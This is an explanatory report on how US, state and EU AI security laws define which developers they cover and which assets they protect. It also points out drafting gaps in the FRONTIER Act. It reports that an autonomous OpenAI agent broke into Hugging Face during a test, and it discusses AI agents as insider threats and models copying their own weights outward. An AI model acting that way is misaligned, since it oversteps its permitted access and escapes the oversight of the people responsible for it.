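# Scope and liability definitions in mandatory security regulation for AI systems

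## What a law requiring AI security has to define

Mandatory security regulation for AI requires the companies that build AI models to protect those models, and the computers and data around them, against theft, tampering and loss of control. Such regulation is new. California's statute on "frontier" models, meaning the most capable ones, took effect in January 2026, and at the start of December 2026 members of the US Congress were considering four main federal proposals. Nuclear plants, chemical works and hospitals have had their own security laws for much longer.

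### Model weights and the two kinds of threat

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model's output is close enough to what its developer wants, which can take months of work on thousands of specialised chips. Copying the finished weights is no harder than copying any other large file. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, which fits on a drive sold for home use.

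Anyone who has a copy of a model's weights can run the model on other hardware. A stolen copy lacks many of the safeguards that keep a commercial model from misuse, such as the developer's filters on users' requests and the staff who close suspicious accounts. The model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests remains in the weights, but a thief can remove it with further training. The developer also cannot recall the copy. Exfiltration is the unauthorised copying or transfer of weights or other protected data out of the developer's systems.

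The familiar danger is an outside attacker, meaning a person, group or state without authorised access that tries to steal, alter or disable what the developer holds. A newer danger is the developer's own AI system. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the breach began during an internal test that prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation (finding and using security flaws).

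Outside attackers and AI agents call for different defences. A developer defends against outsiders by checking identities, encrypting files and monitoring the edge of its network. An AI agent already runs inside the network, often with passwords and permissions that staff gave it, so the developer has to limit what the agent can reach, monitor what it does and keep a means of stopping it. A developer may defend well against one danger and badly against the other. The two can also overlap, since a model that copied its own weights to an outside server would cause the same loss as an outsider who stole them.

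### Six things to settle

A statute that orders developers to secure their systems has six matters to settle.

1. Whom it binds: every firm that uses AI, or only the few that train the largest models.
2. Which assets they must protect. Weights are the obvious candidate, but training code, data, chips and buildings may matter as much.
3. Against which threats. Stopping a lone criminal costs far less than stopping a foreign intelligence service, and neither effort does much to contain a model that is already inside.
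4. To what level, or how much protection is enough.
5. How a firm proves that it complies, whether by its own statement, by an outside audit or by government inspection.
6. What follows when it fails.

A small error in any of these definitions can make the rest ineffective. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill that Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, would require developers to maintain the ability to shut down their systems and to report certain incidents. But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and a reportable incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming is a deliberate attack on a system by testers). Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill as worded would therefore probably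 not cover the incident that prompted it.

A law requiring AI security can state a firm's duties as rules or as standards. A rule fixes in advance what a firm must do, while a standard requires conduct that is, for example, "reasonable" or "adequate" and leaves a regulator or a court to decide afterwards whether the firm met it. Firms can follow a rule without guessing, but new technology may soon make it obsolete. A standard lasts longer, but a firm may learn only later what it required. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, contains both. Developers would have to report a "critical safety incident", such as a theft of weights, within 72 hours. That deadline is a rule, but the clock starts only at a "reasonable belief" that the incident occurred, which is a standard. The largest developers would also face an outside assessment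 of whether they achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest assessors could easily disagree about whether a developer had met that standard.

The sixth item involves a distinction between civil penalties and damages. A firm pays a civil penalty to the state for breaking a rule, whether or not anyone was harmed, and pays damages to a person it harmed. Suppose a firm neglects its duties and thieves copy its model's weights but never use them. The state may seek a penalty, but no member of the public has a loss to sue over. Now suppose the firm did everything the statute required, and a thief still used the model to shut down a hospital's computers. The state has no ground for a penalty, but the hospital may still sue, and a court would have to decide how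 much the firm's compliance counts in its defence.

### One clause from the FRONTIER Act

Section 4 of the FRONTIER Act, in the text of July 2026, would require each "large frontier developer" to write, publish, implement and comply with a frontier AI framework, which is a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must include information on how the developer carries out a list of tasks. The only listed task on securing weights is "Cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer".

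The rest of the bill specifies whom the duty binds, using thresholds for computing power, revenue and AI spending. The protected asset is also fairly clear. The bill defines a model weight as a numerical parameter in a frontier model that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns input into output. It doesn't define "nonpublic," but the term plainly excludes weights that a developer has released for anyone to download. The clause doesn't cover training code, data or chips.

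The drafting is much looser on threats. The clause covers modification and transfer but does not specify who might cause them. A hacker, an employee or the model itself could cause an unauthorised transfer, and the clause does not say which of these a developer should prepare for or how strong an opponent to assume. It also does not mention unauthorised *access* to weights, although the bill's own list of critical safety incidents starts with it. An intruder who got into the weights but neither copied nor changed them would therefore trigger a report, even though the security clause only refers to modification and transfer.

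The clause doesn't set a level of protection. A developer could satisfy its wording by accurately describing weak security and then practising it. The bill leaves minimum requirements for frameworks to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days after enactment to issue them for every task on the list. Those requirements could be demanding or weak, because the bill sets no target for the security of model weights. Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the new version as the least prescriptive of three current federal proposals, with no binding federal safety standards.

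The developer would prove compliance through a yearly third-party audit of whether it has followed its own framework. A licensed private assessor, called an independent verification organisation, would also judge whether the framework is adequate, but only for the very largest developers. The bill sets civil penalties for each day of a violation. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July version, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, mentions no damages for victims but states that generally applicable laws would remain in force, so an injured person would have to rely on ordinary liability law.

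The bill therefore defines who must act, how they prove compliance and what penalty they risk. It mostly defines which assets they must protect, and it leaves damages to other law. It leaves open which threats they must defend against and what level of security they must reach, which together determine most of the cost of security.

### Whether to have a mandate at all

The economic case for a mandate is that if a thief uses a stolen model to attack a power grid or help make a weapon, most of the harm falls on people who never dealt with the developer. A self-interested firm will spend on security only up to the value of what it could lose itself. Public losses could exceed that amount. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk, for example, covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage.

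Competition also discourages companies from working on security, because a rival may use that time to get ahead. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that on 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that his company had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment. A competitor that skipped such work would gain those weeks. A law that binds every company removes that advantage. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) makes this argument about independent monitors inside AI companies, saying it would take legislation to extend the requirement to all of them.

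The alternative to a mandatory law is an accord that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed with President Trump in September 2026. It consists largely of voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Trump has encouraged "self-policing". Rep. Sara Jacobs disagrees, saying in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn’t be the exception".

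Opponents can reply that developers already have good reason to guard their most valuable property. Anthropic's delay supports them as much as it supports the other side, since no federal law required it. But a company's interest in avoiding its own losses is no reason to expect it to pay for defences against a foreign intelligence service when strangers would suffer most of the damage.

Cost is a more serious objection. Much of the cost of audits, security staff and paperwork is fixed, and a large company can spread it over far more revenue than a newcomer can. According to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), a September paper from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, warns of "regulatory moats" and of capture, where an industry gains influence over its regulator. Max von Thun of the Open Markets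 Institute, an anti-monopoly group, makes a related point in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. He thinks many of the labs' safety views are sincere, but points out that the same labs face cheaper competitors and are asking investors for money. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors answer, in a release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, that the bill spares smaller innovators by tying coverage to heavy AI investment. That protects start-ups but does less for a firm that has just crossed the threshold and must compete with companies many times its size.

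A US law does not bind foreign rivals. Tom's Hardware cites a September estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, trailed the leading closed American models by just over four months. Many of these open-weight models come from China. Amodei rejects a halt to development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This objection is stronger against laws that slow development than against a duty to guard weights, because theft is one way a foreign rival could catch up. Still, if Mozilla's figure is right, a well-guarded model keeps its lead for only some months before anyone can download a model of similar general ability.

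### Laws and bills in December 2026

| Law or bill | Main demand | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, reports of critical incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier-safety duties closely related to California's | Law; takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly independent compliance audits | Law; audits begin in 2028 |
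| EU AI Act | Among much else, cybersecurity for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | In force since August 2024; duties on general-purpose models apply since August 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Frameworks, audits, incident reports | In House committees since 23 July 2026; revision under way |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before a model's release | New Senate bill, 3 December 2026 |
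| SAFE AI Act | Government safety standards and evaluators, liability to third parties | Discussion draft |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Ability to stop or shut down covered systems | In a House committee since July 2026 |

The dates for the three states come from Tam's *United States*, a guide for developers and their business partners. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that bill's referral to two House committees, and Targeted News Service published Senator Adam Schiff's announcement of the MONITOR Act.

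The SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence) is different from the "SAFE-AI plan", a hypothetical plan from RAND, a US research institute. Hashim and colleagues compare three federal proposals, leaving out the Kill Switch bill, and rate the SAFE AI Act the strongest, partly because it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

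The federal bills' approach to state AI laws has changed within months. The FRONTIER Act of July would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in several areas, and its sponsors identified the California, New York and Illinois statutes as the target in their summary. The proposal that Trahan summarized on 19 November would instead let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would produce federal savings of about $600 billion through 2035, based on its own assumptions about how fast firms would adopt AI.

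None of the federal proposals is law, and any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Lieu wants his bill passed before then. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but Trump will keep his veto. Even if the SAFE AI Act is enacted, most of its measures would start only 18 months later. For most of 2027, the binding American laws on frontier AI security will therefore probably be those of California and New York.

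## Which developers and models the law covers

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the same two thresholds to determine which companies they cover. A company is a "frontier developer" if it trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it has the heaviest duties if its annual revenue also exceeds $500 million. Utah's HB 286, which died in the state Senate in 2026 after the White House opposed it, used both thresholds too, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). So did the Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft of June 2026 that Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes. Seven weeks later, Reps. Obernolte and Trahan introduced a pared-down version of that draft as the FRONTIER Act.

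Lawmakers want to cover developers whose models could do great harm, but nobody can measure this potential before a model exists, so every coverage test relies on a proxy. Five tests are in use or under discussion: the computing power used in training, the developer's revenue, its spending on AI, the model's results on capability tests, and an official's decision to name a particular model.

| Law or proposal | Training compute | Test of company size |
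|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 (presumption of systemic risk) | None |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Heaviest duties: revenue over $500 million in the previous calendar year |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 | Heaviest duties: annual revenue over $500 million |
| Utah HB 286 (failed) | Over 10^26 | Heaviest duties: at least $500 million a year |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Over 10^26 | Heaviest duties: annual revenue over $500 million |
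| FRONTIER Act, "large" developer | Over 10^26 | Over 36 months: revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" developer | Over 10^26 | Over 36 months: revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending |
| Anthropic's proposal of July 2025 | No fixed figure | About $100 million in yearly revenue, or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending |

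### Counting training compute

The main advantage of a compute test is that the law can impose duties before the finished weights exist. A developer has to reserve chips before a training run, so it knows roughly how much computing power the run will use. Compute is also a fair guide to ability, since models trained with more of it have on average been more capable.

The usual estimate multiplies three things: the number of parameters (another word for weights), the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data, and six. The six comes from the arithmetic of training. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards takes about four more. For a model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens of training data, the sum is:

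6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25

Suppose a developer trains a model using 9 × 10^25 operations, a tenth short of the American threshold of 10^26. The developer then puts the model through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour succeeded. If this adds 15% to the compute, the total rises to 1.035 × 10^26, just over the threshold. A law that counted only the original run would miss this model. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, from the U.S. House of Representatives, would cover it, because its definition of a frontier model also counts "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification". California's wording is nearly identical. The EU threshold is 10^25, so the original run alone would have exceeded it ninefold.

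Even when later training counts toward the total, a developer has some choice about what to include. Reinforcement learning has two stages: the model generates attempts, at about two operations per parameter per token, and then training adjusts the weights, at about six. The bill doesn't specify whether the first stage counts. Suppose the same developer generates three trillion tokens of attempts and trains on each once. Adjusting the weights adds 9 × 10^24 operations, for a total of 9.9 × 10^25, which keeps the model under the threshold. Counting generation as well brings the total to 1.02 × 10^26, which puts it over. A developer near the threshold could therefore decide whether the law covers it by choosing how to count, and no outsider would see that choice.

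The bill defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature, but the phrase "other substantial modification" in the compute definition plainly means further training. The Under Secretary would have to write criteria for the term within 180 days, and could resolve this conflict only by giving the term different meanings in different places.

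The bill's definition of a frontier model also handles unfinished training runs poorly. The bill binds a company that has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, but it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Under a literal reading, a run that has reached only 6 × 10^25 operations has not yet produced a frontier model, even if the developer plans to pass the threshold. This gap matters for a security law because developers save copies of the weights throughout a run, and a thief could steal one. California avoids the problem by also counting the compute a developer intends to use.

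The bill covers only foundation models, meaning models trained on broad data and designed for general use. It would not cover a specialised model for designing proteins or finding software flaws, however much compute was used to train it.

### Revenue and spending

The FRONTIER Act has three tiers of developer, and each tier adds duties to those of the tier below. Every company above the compute threshold must publish a report on each new model it deploys and must report critical safety incidents. Large developers must also have a frontier AI framework, which includes a duty to secure model weights, and very large developers also need an independent verification organisation. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July 2026 analysis from the Canary Institute, estimates that roughly five companies are in the top tier.

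Spread over three years, the bill's revenue threshold for large developers is about $17 million a year, far below California's $500 million, and its spending threshold is about $333 million a year. The bill also tests companies more often, on the first day of every month. California uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose revenue passes $500 million in March 2027 becomes a large developer there only in January 2028. A fast-growing company could train a new model in those nine months.

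The bill tests spending as well as revenue because a lab can raise billions from investors and train a frontier model without selling anything. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls this the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder who now runs Safe Superintelligence, which investors valued at $32 billion. The paper credits the July bill with closing the loophole. The lowest tier has no revenue floor, and the spending test counts money whether a company books it as an immediate expense or a long-term investment.

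The fix is only partial, because a developer must meet both financial tests to count as large. A lab that spent $5 billion in three years and earned $40 million would stay in the lowest tier. The bill would require it to report a theft of its weights but not to prevent one. The lab also wouldn't have to register with the government, since that requirement also starts at the large-developer tier. The Canary Institute wants to extend the registry to every frontier developer, which would identify such labs but not impose any security requirements on them.

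A revenue test makes sense for requirements that a small business can't afford. It makes much less sense as a second condition for a company that has already spent $1 billion on AI, which can afford locks and security staff. A lab's model weights are just as valuable to a thief if the lab has no customers. Congress could drop the revenue condition from the duty to secure weights without covering any small firms.

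Trahan's revision may have changed some of this. Targeted News Service reported that her November summary came with a promise of the full text, but Broadband Breakfast reported ten days later that the text had not appeared. Lau and colleagues list changes to the bill's approach to state laws, to incident reporting, and to audits of AI systems that help build their successors. They mention no change to the thresholds, so the July figures remain the best guide. Hashim and colleagues report that Obernolte had not formally joined the new version by 4 December.

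### Capability tests and official designation

A law could instead cover models based on tests of what they can do. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review before release. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified benchmarking process that would identify the models it covers.

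A capability test can identify a dangerous model that was trained with too little compute to meet a threshold of 10^26 operations. Its weakness for a security law is that it requires a working model, and by the time one exists, the weights have already spent weeks or months on the developer's network, perhaps badly guarded. If the test is classified, the developer can't run it in advance, which makes planning even harder. Results can also go out of date, because new tools or a little further training may give a model abilities it lacked when tested.

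The EU uses both a compute threshold and official judgement. The European Commission presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries systemic risk, but the developer may present evidence that it does not. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The act lists the factors the Commission should consider, including the model's size, its benchmark results and how many businesses use it.

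Without such a list, designation can be abrupt. Also in June 2026, the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from public use. The Commerce Department rescinded the controls by the end of the month but kept the right to reconsider. Members of both parties demanded to know the legal basis, and a legal technology company sued. Those controls concerned access to the models rather than their security, but a developer still can't plan a year's worth of defences around a decision that may be made and reversed within a month. Designation works better as a supplement to a published threshold, covering the few models the threshold misses under criteria written into the statute.

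### Capable models below the line

A compute threshold may soon miss more than a few models. DeepSeek-V3 matched leading American models on many benchmarks when the Chinese company DeepSeek released it in December 2024. According to its technical report, it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on any one token. The usual estimate, which counts only the parameters in use, gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for its training, or roughly a thirtieth of the American threshold.

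Distillation can shrink the compute figure further. A developer has a large model produce answers and trains a smaller model to imitate them. The smaller model gains part of the large one's ability, but none of the large model's compute counts towards the smaller model's total under the thresholds in California and in the FRONTIER Act. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, before later amendments, did cover a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute.

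The FRONTIER Act also covers distilled models, but through its emergency powers rather than its definition of a frontier model. An emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce against a model would by default extend to any new model trained "in substantial part" on that model's outputs, and to any version that someone had fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model. A distilled model below 10^26 operations is therefore not subject to the ordinary duties and comes under the bill only in an emergency involving the model it was distilled from.

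As training methods improve, developers need less compute for the same ability. Suppose the requirement halves every year. A model as capable as one that takes 10^26 operations today would take 5 × 10^25 next year and 2.5 × 10^25 the year after, so a threshold fixed at 10^26 would miss it in both years. Letting an official lower the threshold would address this, but the bill only allows the Under Secretary to "increase" the compute, revenue and spending thresholds. The Under Secretary must review them at least every two years to see whether an increase is warranted.

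That limit conflicts with the bill's own criteria. The Under Secretary must set each threshold at the level best calculated to include the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest, accounting for efficiency gains. If the best level were 3 × 10^25, the Under Secretary could not choose it. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the power as "calibrated to reach the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk", but raising a threshold can only remove developers from coverage.

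There is a good reason to let officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it. An official who could lower it could bring hundreds of companies under federal regulation with little warning and without a vote in Congress. The Canary Institute nonetheless wants officials to be able to lower the threshold rather than raise it. The European Commission can move its threshold either way, subject to objection by the European Parliament and the member states. Congress could allow the same within limits, for example by letting officials lower the threshold as far as 10^25 with 180 days' notice, which is already the minimum notice for an increase. California leaves the decision to its legislature and has a state department recommend updates every year.

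### Affiliates and firms that modify models

Company-size tests need a rule on corporate groups, or a large company could avoid them by putting its AI work into a subsidiary with no revenue. The FRONTIER Act adds together the figures of a developer and its affiliates. But it defines an affiliate as an entity that controls, is controlled by, or is under common control with another "through an intermediary". The standard formula in American securities law covers control exercised "directly, or indirectly through one or more intermediaries". The drafters seem to have left out direct control by mistake. Read literally, the definition would cover a parent that owned its AI lab through a holding company but not one that owned the lab outright.

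A court might well correct such an obvious mistake, but a company facing penalties of up to $1 million a day would have a strong incentive to argue for the literal reading. The bill doesn't define "control" either, so it is unclear how it would treat a technology company that holds a large minority stake in a lab and also supplies its chips.

The bill is also unclear about firms that build on someone else's model. Suppose a small company downloads an open-weight model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and fine-tunes it with 10^22 operations of its own, or 0.005% of the original amount. The bill counts the original run as well as later modifications, so the company now has a frontier model, and arguably it has "trained" one. But the definition can also be read to mean that only the compute a developer itself used makes it a frontier developer, in which case the company would have no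 duties. Under the first reading, a small company would have only the lowest tier's duties, but thousands of firms fine-tune open models.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. In this example, the firm would need almost 7 × 10^25 operations to reach that threshold. Any such fraction is somewhat arbitrary, and much less training can remove a model's safeguards, but a firm can at least tell whether it has exceeded the threshold.

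### Broken cross-references

The July text also has faulty cross-references. Section 2 numbers its definitions from (1) to (22), but other provisions refer to them by letter. For example, a frontier developer must have used an amount of compute that meets the specifications in "subsection (l)", which does not exist in section 2. The power to raise thresholds likewise refers to subsections (k), (l), (o) and (v).

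| Reference in the bill | Definition it should point to |
|---|---|
| Subsection (k) | (11) Frontier developer |
| Subsection (l) | (12) Frontier model |
| Subsection (o) | (15) Large frontier developer |
| Subsection (p) | (16) Material modification |
| Subsection (t) | (20) Substantial modification |
| Subsection (v) | (22) Very large frontier developer |

K, L and V are the eleventh, twelfth and twenty-second letters of the alphabet, so an earlier draft almost certainly lettered its definitions, and someone later switched to numbers without updating the references. Another reference also looks outdated. When changing a threshold, the Under Secretary must consider the effect on "the entities subject to sections 5 and 6", but section 6 only makes the tiers cumulative, and most of the duties are in sections 4 and 5.

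The errors are worth correcting before enactment, even though a judge would probably see what Congress meant, because the reference to subsection (l) is in the definition that determines whether the bill applies to a company. A committee clerk could correct them all in an afternoon.

### Covering companies instead of models

Under most of these repairs, coverage starts with a model. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that it should start with the company, using a trigger such as its spending on AI research and development. They consider training compute an increasingly poor guide to a model's ability, partly because developers now gain so much from reinforcement learning and from letting a model reason longer when it answers. They also argue that many risks come from a company's overall conduct, such as how it uses unreleased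 models internally, which no single model's compute reflects.

The argument is especially strong for security because an intruder breaks into a company's network, where one set of passwords, code repositories and administrators may serve every model the company has. Some of what is worth stealing, such as a better training method, isn't specific to one model. The developer in the earlier example must defend the same network at 9 × 10^25 operations as at 1.035 × 10^26. Under a compute test, its duties begin late in reinforcement learning, whereas a test of yearly spending would have applied to it well before the run started.

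A company test misses a small lab with an efficient and dangerous model, and so does a compute test if the model is efficient enough. The law could reach such a lab more easily through designation. Companies could also split their research among several firms to stay below a spending limit, so a company test depends even more on a sound definition of affiliates.

Defining an AI company is also difficult. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework under which an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress to operate, and a smaller one would need a charter from a new federal authority. The framework doesn't define "AI company", so it might cover a bank that trains its own fraud detector or a carmaker that spends heavily on driver assistance, though neither holds model weights that a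 foreign intelligence service would want for building weapons. A test based on compute would easily exclude both.

The FRONTIER Act already uses both approaches, but a large developer must meet the compute, revenue and spending tests together, so a company that fails any one of them has no duty to secure its weights. The duty would do more for security if it applied to any developer that had either trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or spent, say, $1 billion in three years on developing general-purpose models. It would then cover a lab without revenue, and a heavy spender whose best model is just below the compute threshold. It would also cover a few companies with little worth stealing, which a regulator could exempt.

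A law that uses a company test to decide which developers it covers must still specify which of their models need protection. Under the July text, a large developer's framework has to apply to each of its frontier models. A distilled model below the frontier threshold, stored on the same servers and perhaps nearly as capable, would get only the protection the company chose to give it.

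## Which hardware, software and data must be protected

A law on AI security has to specify its covered assets, meaning everything that developers must secure. American laws and bills on frontier AI mostly name only the model's weights. EU law also covers the machines that hold the model, and the security rules for payment cards extend to every computer that connects to the protected data.

### Weights and nothing else

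California's SB 53 has the narrowest wording in force. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), a large developer's framework must address how the developer secures "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer. The FRONTIER Act would instead protect "nonpublic" weights, which can cover different cases. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them online. During that week the weights were nonpublic, but a lawyer could argue that Meta had already released them. A developer that gives its weights to a cloud company could try to argue the same.

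"Nonpublic" also has a weakness. If a thief posts stolen weights online, they stop being nonpublic, and the developer's duty to secure its remaining copies ends. That duty matters even after the leak because it also covers tampering, and a developer that serves millions of customers needs its own copy intact. "Unreleased" handles this case better, since the developer never released the weights. A drafter could solve the problems with both terms by protecting all weights that the developer has not itself made available to the general public.

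The July text of the FRONTIER Act, from the U.S. House of Representatives, defines a model weight as a number that "is in a frontier model", "is adjusted through training", and helps turn input into output. This definition works well for a finished model stored in one file, but less well for the other things a lab stores.

The bill's doubtful coverage of unfinished training runs also affects checkpoints, the copies of the weights that a developer saves partway through. A checkpoint from a quarter of the way through a run of 3 × 10^26 operations has used only 7.5 × 10^25, so on a literal reading its weights are not in a frontier model, even after the run has finished. A thief who took it would still save a quarter of the cost of the run. Checkpoints usually also contain other data, such as the two running averages that common training methods keep for each weight to guide its next adjustment.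 These averages play no part in turning input into output, so they fail the third condition, although anyone resuming the training would want them.

Compressed copies are probably covered. Developers often shrink a model by rounding each weight, for example from 16 bits to four, which cuts a two-terabyte file to half a terabyte and makes it four times quicker to steal. A developer could claim the rounded number fails the second condition because training never adjusted it. A court would probably reject that claim, since the rounded number is only a less exact copy of the trained one. Adding the words "or derived from such a parameter" would settle the question.

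Adapters are harder. An adapter is a small set of extra numbers that changes a model's behaviour without altering the original weights. Take a grid of weights, W, with 16,384 rows and 16,384 columns, or about 268 million numbers. A common type of adapter leaves W alone and trains two thin grids, B and A, measuring 16,384 by 16 and 16 by 16,384. The model then uses:

W + B × A

The two thin grids together hold 524,288 numbers, about 0.2% as many as W. Training adjusts them and they affect the output, so they meet two of the conditions. It is unclear whether they are "in" a frontier model when they are stored in a separate file. A California Assembly committee's analysis of an earlier frontier AI bill defines fine-tuning as "adjusting the model weights", which has a similar problem because an adapter leaves those weights unchanged. An adapter is of little use without the model it was made for,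 but it can hold the most sensitive part of a system, such as a specialised skill that a developer added for a military customer.

The definition clearly excludes training code, training data and algorithmic secrets (unpublished methods for training a model more cheaply or better), though thieves want these too. In March 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing more than 500 confidential files about Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer. None of that would count as a model weight. A method that halves the compute needed for a given ability can be worth as much to a well-funded rival as one set of weights, and it stays useful for longer because the rival can use it again for its next model.

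Leaving out training data also weakens the protection of the weights. An intruder can plant false or malicious examples in the data without touching the weights. The developer's authorised training run then produces weights with a flaw the intruder chose. It would be hard to call this "unauthorized modification" of the weights, although the result is the same.

Replacing "weights" with "model" would not necessarily help. *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026), the U.S. House of Representatives text that preceded the FRONTIER Act, defines an AI model as "the set of parameter values or weights" that make up a mathematical function. The draft would also have directed the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to examine the measures that protect weights, Cybersecurity Dive reported in June 2026.

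Still, there is a good case for a narrow definition. Weights are large files in recognisable formats, so a developer can list every machine that holds them and an auditor can check the list. An algorithmic secret may fit in a paragraph, and employees take it with them when they change jobs. A law that ordered developers to keep such knowledge secret would soon interfere with hiring and research publication. Training code and data raise this difficulty less because they are files on known machines, and Congress could at least require developers to protect them from tampering.

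### Machines, products and chips

Broader definitions are normal in other industries. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025), a RAND study of seven American security regimes, lists "systems, data, and physical assets" as what security requirements protect. The EU's AI Act is closer to this pattern than the American bills are. Article 55 requires the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The act does not define that infrastructure, but the ordinary meaning would include the servers, the chips and probably the buildings. One of the act's recitals, introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation but create no duties, suggests securing "model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets".

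The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that developers can sign to help show compliance, gives more detail in its chapter on safety and security. Signatories keep a register of every device and location that stores the weights, encrypt stored copies, and restrict which people and software can reach them. They also check training data for signs of tampering. Although the EU text describes the protected asset broadly, most of the detailed measures concern unreleased weights, which California also protects, and the machines and access routes around them.

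The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that companies put on the EU market and that can connect to a device or network. A product includes any remote data processing it needs for one of its functions, if the manufacturer designed or is responsible for the processing software. A chatbot app for phones would be covered, and the servers that run its model plausibly would be too. An unreleased model in a research cluster would not be covered, because nobody has put it on the market. Unlike SB 53, the act protects customers from insecure products, and most of its duties apply only from December 2027, so it is poorly suited to protecting a lab's most capable model from theft.

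The broadest U.S. list of assets appeared in a Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S.5616). Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced it on 19 December 2024, and it lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later. The bill covered four kinds of asset and set very different duties for each.

| Asset in S.5616 | Who would have had a duty | The duty |
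|---|---|---|
| Model weights "and other sensitive information" | Developers of covered models | Follow federal cybersecurity standards and report on doing so |
| Advanced chips, and computers containing them | Sellers | Identify foreign customers and report risky ones |
| Rented computing | Cloud companies | Identify foreign customers and report risky ones |
| Data centres with a capacity of 10^20 operations per second | Owners | Report the location and the owner's name |

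Only the first row is a security duty in the usual sense. Under the rules on chips and rented computing, the government would have learned who was buying the chips or computing time to train a model, but data centres would not have had to take security measures. The term "covered data center" in the definitions could easily suggest that they would.

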